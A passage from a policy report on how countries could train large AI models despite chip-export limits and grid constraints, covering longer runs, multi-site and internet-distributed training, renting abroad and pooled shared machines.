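| United Arab Emirates | G42's licence covers 29% | Likely: 200 MW in commissioning, 1 GW under construction | G42 and American partners | Chips, unless BIS approves more |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's licence covers 29% | Doubtful: 100 MW site out to tender | Humain, still raising money | Chips, then power |
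| France | No destination licence | Possible at a prepared site; 1 GW campus announced | MGX, Mistral and other investors | Power |
| Finland and Sweden | No destination licence | Possible only for a project already under way | Commercial developers | Power |
| United Kingdom | No destination licence | Unlikely: new sites open in late 2029 | Commercial developers | Power |
| Germany | No destination licence | Very unlikely: new sites open in mid-2030 | Commercial developers, perhaps EU funds | Power |
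| South Korea | No destination licence | Very unlikely: new sites open in spring 2030 | Large domestic companies | Power |
| Japan | No destination licence | Unlikely near Tokyo: queue of over five years | Large domestic companies | Power |
| India | No destination licence | Unlikely: about 39 months for a grid-connected site | Foreign operators, with tax relief | Power |
| China | Domestic chips and limited imports | Yes | The state and large companies | Chips |

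## Longer runs, several sites and foreign data centres

Most of the countries in the last table could buy the chips for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's but could not power them at one site by the end of 2028. A developer in that position has three lawful options: run fewer chips for longer, spread them over several sites, or use chips in another country.

| Method | Chips needed | Power at one site | National supply |
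|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run | Fewer | Less | Lower peak, same energy |
| Several sites | The same or more | Less | No relief |
| Foreign data centre | None at home | None at home | None at home |

A longer run or a split run still needs any US licence that applied before.

### Fewer chips for longer

As in the first section's examples, a given run needs a fixed number of chip-hours, so doubling its duration halves the number of chips and the peak load but leaves the total energy unchanged. The table shows a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's spread over longer periods, at 40% utilisation.

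| Duration | GB300s | Peak load | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 121,000 | 325 MW | 780 GWh |
| 200 days | 60,500 | 163 MW | 780 GWh |
| 325 days | 37,000 | 100 MW | 780 GWh |
| 650 days | 18,600 | 50 MW | 780 GWh |

The lower load helps a country whose power lines or plants lack capacity at the peak hour, but it doesn't help a hydropower country in a dry year. The cost of renting chips stays the same because it depends on chip-hours. Only those who buy chips save money, which is why Malagon and colleagues favoured 150-day schedules for Brazil and Mexico.

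Small projects can gain a lot from longer runs. One megawatt of H100s at 30% utilisation performs about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, almost exactly what training Apertus 70B took. A laboratory that can train for a year could produce a model of that size without crossing the 1 MW grid threshold. But it would have to train through the season of highest electricity demand, and each extra month would cost about $0.4 million for the 25-person team budgeted earlier.

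### Why very long runs lose

Chips and training methods improve while a run is under way. Suppose a dollar spent on chips a year from now buys 1.35 times as much computing, and better methods get three times as much out of each operation. A developer who waits a year then gets about four times as much useful training per day for the same money. If that developer then trains for one year, while a rival starts now and trains for two, both finish on the same day, but the one who waited has done about twice as much useful training.

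Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turn this into a formula. For a fixed budget and deadline:

Useful training ∝ e^(g × start time) × (deadline − start time)

Here g is the combined yearly growth rate of computing per dollar and of methods. Starting later raises the first factor and shrinks the second. The product is largest when:

Best length of run, in years = 1 ÷ g

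Their 2022 estimates were 0.28 for hardware and 0.54 for methods, which give a best run length of 1.2 years. Hardware progress alone would give 3.6 years. If the budget also grows while the developer waits, the best length falls to 6.5 months. A case added in May 2026, in which the developer keeps buying newer chips during the run, gives 10.2 months.

Epoch AI has since updated the inputs in the example above to threefold a year for methods and 1.35-fold a year for hardware. These give growth rates of 1.10 and 0.30 and a best run length of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

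Progress in methods matters most and is the hardest part to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that all fall between roughly threefold and fourfold a year, but published figures go as high as sixtyfold. With hardware progress held at 1.35-fold:

| Yearly gain from methods | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months |
| 4-fold | 7.1 months |
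| 60-fold | 2.7 months |

The twofold row may suit a national project better than the others, because small runs seem to gain less from new methods than large ones do.

A run slightly shorter or longer than the best length loses almost no training. A run x times the best length achieves x × e^(1 − x) of the maximum possible training. A run a third longer than the best length loses about 4%, one twice the best length loses 26%, and the 650-day run in the first table would lose 44%.

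This helps the UAE. G42 would need about 346 days to complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's with the chips its licence covers. That is a third longer than the best length, so the delay itself would waste little. The chips would draw about 94 MW, less than half of what the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi can supply. But G42 would have to give every licensed chip to one model for nearly a year, which its other customers might not accept.

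The formula assumes that developers want the most training per dollar by a fixed date. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post, tests that assumption against real runs. According to a response in the post, developers do mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but a limit of about a year should still roughly hold. A public laboratory has less market share to lose, but its users would also prefer the better of two models released on the same day.

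The formula doesn't apply to a small project that rents its chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that such a project should wait as long as it can and then train briefly on many chips. In autumn 2026 there was less reason to wait than usual, because rental prices were rising.

Frontier developers are also approaching the limit on run length. Their training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers who want to keep increasing computation at the same rate will need more chips at once, and more power for them.

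### Combining sites after every step

Data parallelism can work between sites as well as within one. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and the sites exchange and average their corrections after every step. With an efficient ring arrangement, each site sends:

Data per exchange = 2 × (sites − 1) ÷ sites × parameters × bits per parameter

If the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model is split between two sites, each exchange in 16-bit form is 60 GB in each direction. If a step covers 6 million tokens, the run has a million steps, and finishing in 60 days allows 5.2 seconds for each. The link must then carry about 93 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) continuously. Dedicated fibre can carry that much, but an ordinary internet connection can't.

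### Combining sites less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets the sites train separately for many steps before they combine their results. Each site then calculates how much its parameters have changed since it started. The software averages these changes across the sites and applies the average as one large correction. It also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous corrections forward and works better than simply averaging the models.

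| Exchange for the 30-billion-parameter run | Average speed each way | Total sent by each site |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit | 93 Gbit/s | 60,000 TB |
| Every 100 steps, 16-bit | 0.93 Gbit/s | 600 TB |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 0.23 Gbit/s | 150 TB |

The fifteen university basements, which were unsuitable for ordinary training, could now be used. Each would need about 0.4 Gbit/s of bandwidth and 35 H100s, whose combined memory would hold the whole model and its training values.

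Splitting a run across sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much. Extending that trend to fifteen sites gives a factor of about 1.7. The run would then draw 1.25 MW instead of 0.74 MW, or about 84 kW per basement.

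More recent tests suggest a smaller loss. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters across eight separate groups of chips. The largest averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the same model under ordinary training. But that model was trained on only 141 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a national model needs.

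Their version also lets the sites train without waiting for one another. Each site sends a piece of its model at every step while it keeps training, and a central program merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even with software that could drop failed chips and continue.

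A site that loses power no longer stops the whole run, so the method would suit flexible grid connections. Sites in different regions could accept power cuts at different hours. The team also tested chips that were available only part of the time, as they might be overnight. Adding three times the regular number of chips for half of the computation reduced the training time by 38%, with no loss of quality.

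*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a test over real distances, in which the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 Gbit/s. Training was about as fast as in a single data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. The paper calls the second comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning ordinary training would have reserved much faster links.

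### Training over the internet

Independent groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run up to March 2026. At least seventy participants took part over the whole run, up to twenty at a time, each supplying at least eight B200 chips. They alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchanging results, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time training. They compressed the data in each exchange by a factor of more than 146, mainly by sending only the largest corrections to the model and saving the rest for later.

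The table compares the model with two earlier internet runs and two models from conventional clusters. The FLOP figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and random guessing scores 25. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
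| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10bn | 1tn | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | Over the internet | 40bn | 1.2tn | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72bn | 1.1tn | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | In one cluster | 65bn | 1.4tn | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 70bn | 2tn | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches conventional models trained with similar computation, though one of them, Llama 2, dates from 2023 and the training texts differ. The run was about as large as those for Soofi S and EuroLLM-22B. A participant's site with eight chips would draw only about 22 kW, far below any grid threshold in this field.

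Chips are a bigger obstacle. Each participant needed eight B200s because it had to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, a company post about distributed training at 100 billion parameters, puts the cost at about $50 an hour per participant and says almost nobody can join at that price. Other groups divide the model's layers among participants, so each needs less memory.

Internet training runs are also much smaller than frontier runs. GPT-6 Astra's run was about 2,000 times as large as Covenant-72B's. Epoch AI found that internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year at the end of 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It sees no technical barrier to a frontier-scale internet run but doubts that anyone will assemble the chips for one this decade. A network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could complete about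 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, three times as much as Apertus 70B took.

These methods also weaken the US rule that counts linked data centres together, unless BIS treats a shared training run as a link. Otherwise, a Chinese company could spread a run across data centres that have no other link.

### Splitting a frontier-scale run

A large developer can afford dedicated fibre between sites, which lets it use ordinary training methods with no loss of quality. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained at several sites.

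Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a much larger case, a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to a gas power plant with 300–800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of fibre joins them in a ring. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. The analysis proceeds in three steps:

- **Time available.** A 100-day run has about 1.8 million training steps, or one every 5 seconds. To slow training by no more than 5%, each exchange must take less than a quarter of a second.
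- **Distance.** Light in fibre needs about 24 milliseconds to cover the ring, well within the limit.
- **Capacity.** Sending the corrections in the remaining time takes 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The bigger drawbacks are extra points of failure, more complicated software and separate permits for every site and stretch of fibre. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split runs only when they run out of power.

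A country with a weaker grid reaches that point sooner. In South Korea, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's could use seven sites of about 46 MW outside the Seoul region, each below the 50 MW limit for the proposed exemption from grid-impact assessment. At Epoch AI's prices, 1,000 km of fibre would cost about $60 million, compared with roughly $7 billion for the sites. Officials might still assess the seven sites as one project, and KEPCO could refuse to supply any site where the local grid was full.

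Splitting a run across several sites leaves the country's total load unchanged, but it can reduce the amount of load lost suddenly if the sites are far enough apart that a single fault doesn't disconnect them all. Seven sites around Dublin, for example, would be little better than one in this respect.

### Renting abroad

A laboratory that rents chips in another country needs neither an import licence nor a grid connection. The US limit on data-centre customers covers only companies from D:5 countries and Macau, so a Vietnamese or Brazilian laboratory could rent 527 H100s in Japan for the hypothetical run. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the run's 758,000 chip-hours would cost about $2.1 million.

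Distance hardly matters for training. The 6 trillion tokens take up about 24 TB, which a 1 Gbit/s connection can send in just over two days. The finished model is 60 GB and takes about eight minutes to send back. Legal restrictions are a bigger obstacle if the text includes court files or health records that must stay in the country.

The country hosting the data centre keeps legal control of the machine. Its courts can order the operator to hand over data or stop the work, and its government can change the rules on foreign customers, as the United States has just done for Chinese customers. A laboratory can limit the damage by copying its checkpoints home, which would take about an hour per copy for the hypothetical model. If access were suddenly cut off, the laboratory would lose its place in the queue and perhaps its deposit, but it would keep the training already done.

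Serving the model abroad creates a more lasting dependence than training it there, but a country could train abroad and serve at home. The 100 H100s in the earlier budget would draw only about 0.14 MW, although a local buyer in Brazil or Vietnam would need a licence for those too.

### Sharing a machine

MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona is an example of a shared machine. The European supercomputing body EuroHPC owns it and shared its cost with Spain, Portugal and Türkiye. The Turkish models for legal text mentioned in the first section were trained on it. Its 4,480 H100s would draw about 6.3 MW at full load, all of it from the Spanish grid. At the 20% utilisation the Turkish team reported, the full set of chips could complete the hypothetical run in two weeks, but the team has to share them with scientists from across Europe.

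Several think tanks want mid-sized countries to cooperate more closely on AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them alone can match the United States or China, but together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organise such cooperation.

A shared computer is one form this could take. Suppose ten countries together buy 13,000 GB300s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, the site would cost about $0.8 billion. At the H100 price used by Malagon and colleagues, the chips and servers alone would cost $1.3 billion. Each country would pay an equal share of $80–130 million, less than the $166 million Brazil has budgeted for its own machine.

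If the members spent the money separately, each would have about 1,300 chips and would need 1,000 days for the same run, almost four times the longest useful length. Pooling therefore makes a frontier-scale run possible for countries that could not finish one in time on their own.

But it does so only if they agree to train one model together. If every member wants its own model, each gets the whole machine for about 36 days a year, which is the same amount of computation as owning a tenth of it. The members would still save on engineers and could put the machine on whichever grid has the most spare capacity.

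The first dispute would be over which country should be the host. Portugal or Mexico would not need the destination licence that Brazil or Indonesia probably would. Admitting a member from Country Group D:5, such as Iraq, could trigger the limit on data-centre customers. The members would also have to agree on languages, copyright and who may use the finished model. Even the European Union, which has common institutions and a shared budget, has been slow to start its gigafactories.

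The host country would have the same legal power over the machine as the host of any other foreign data centre. The members could sign a treaty promising each of them access, and store copies of each checkpoint in all ten capitals to protect finished work. If the host broke the treaty, the other nine would keep their models but lose the chips they had paid for.
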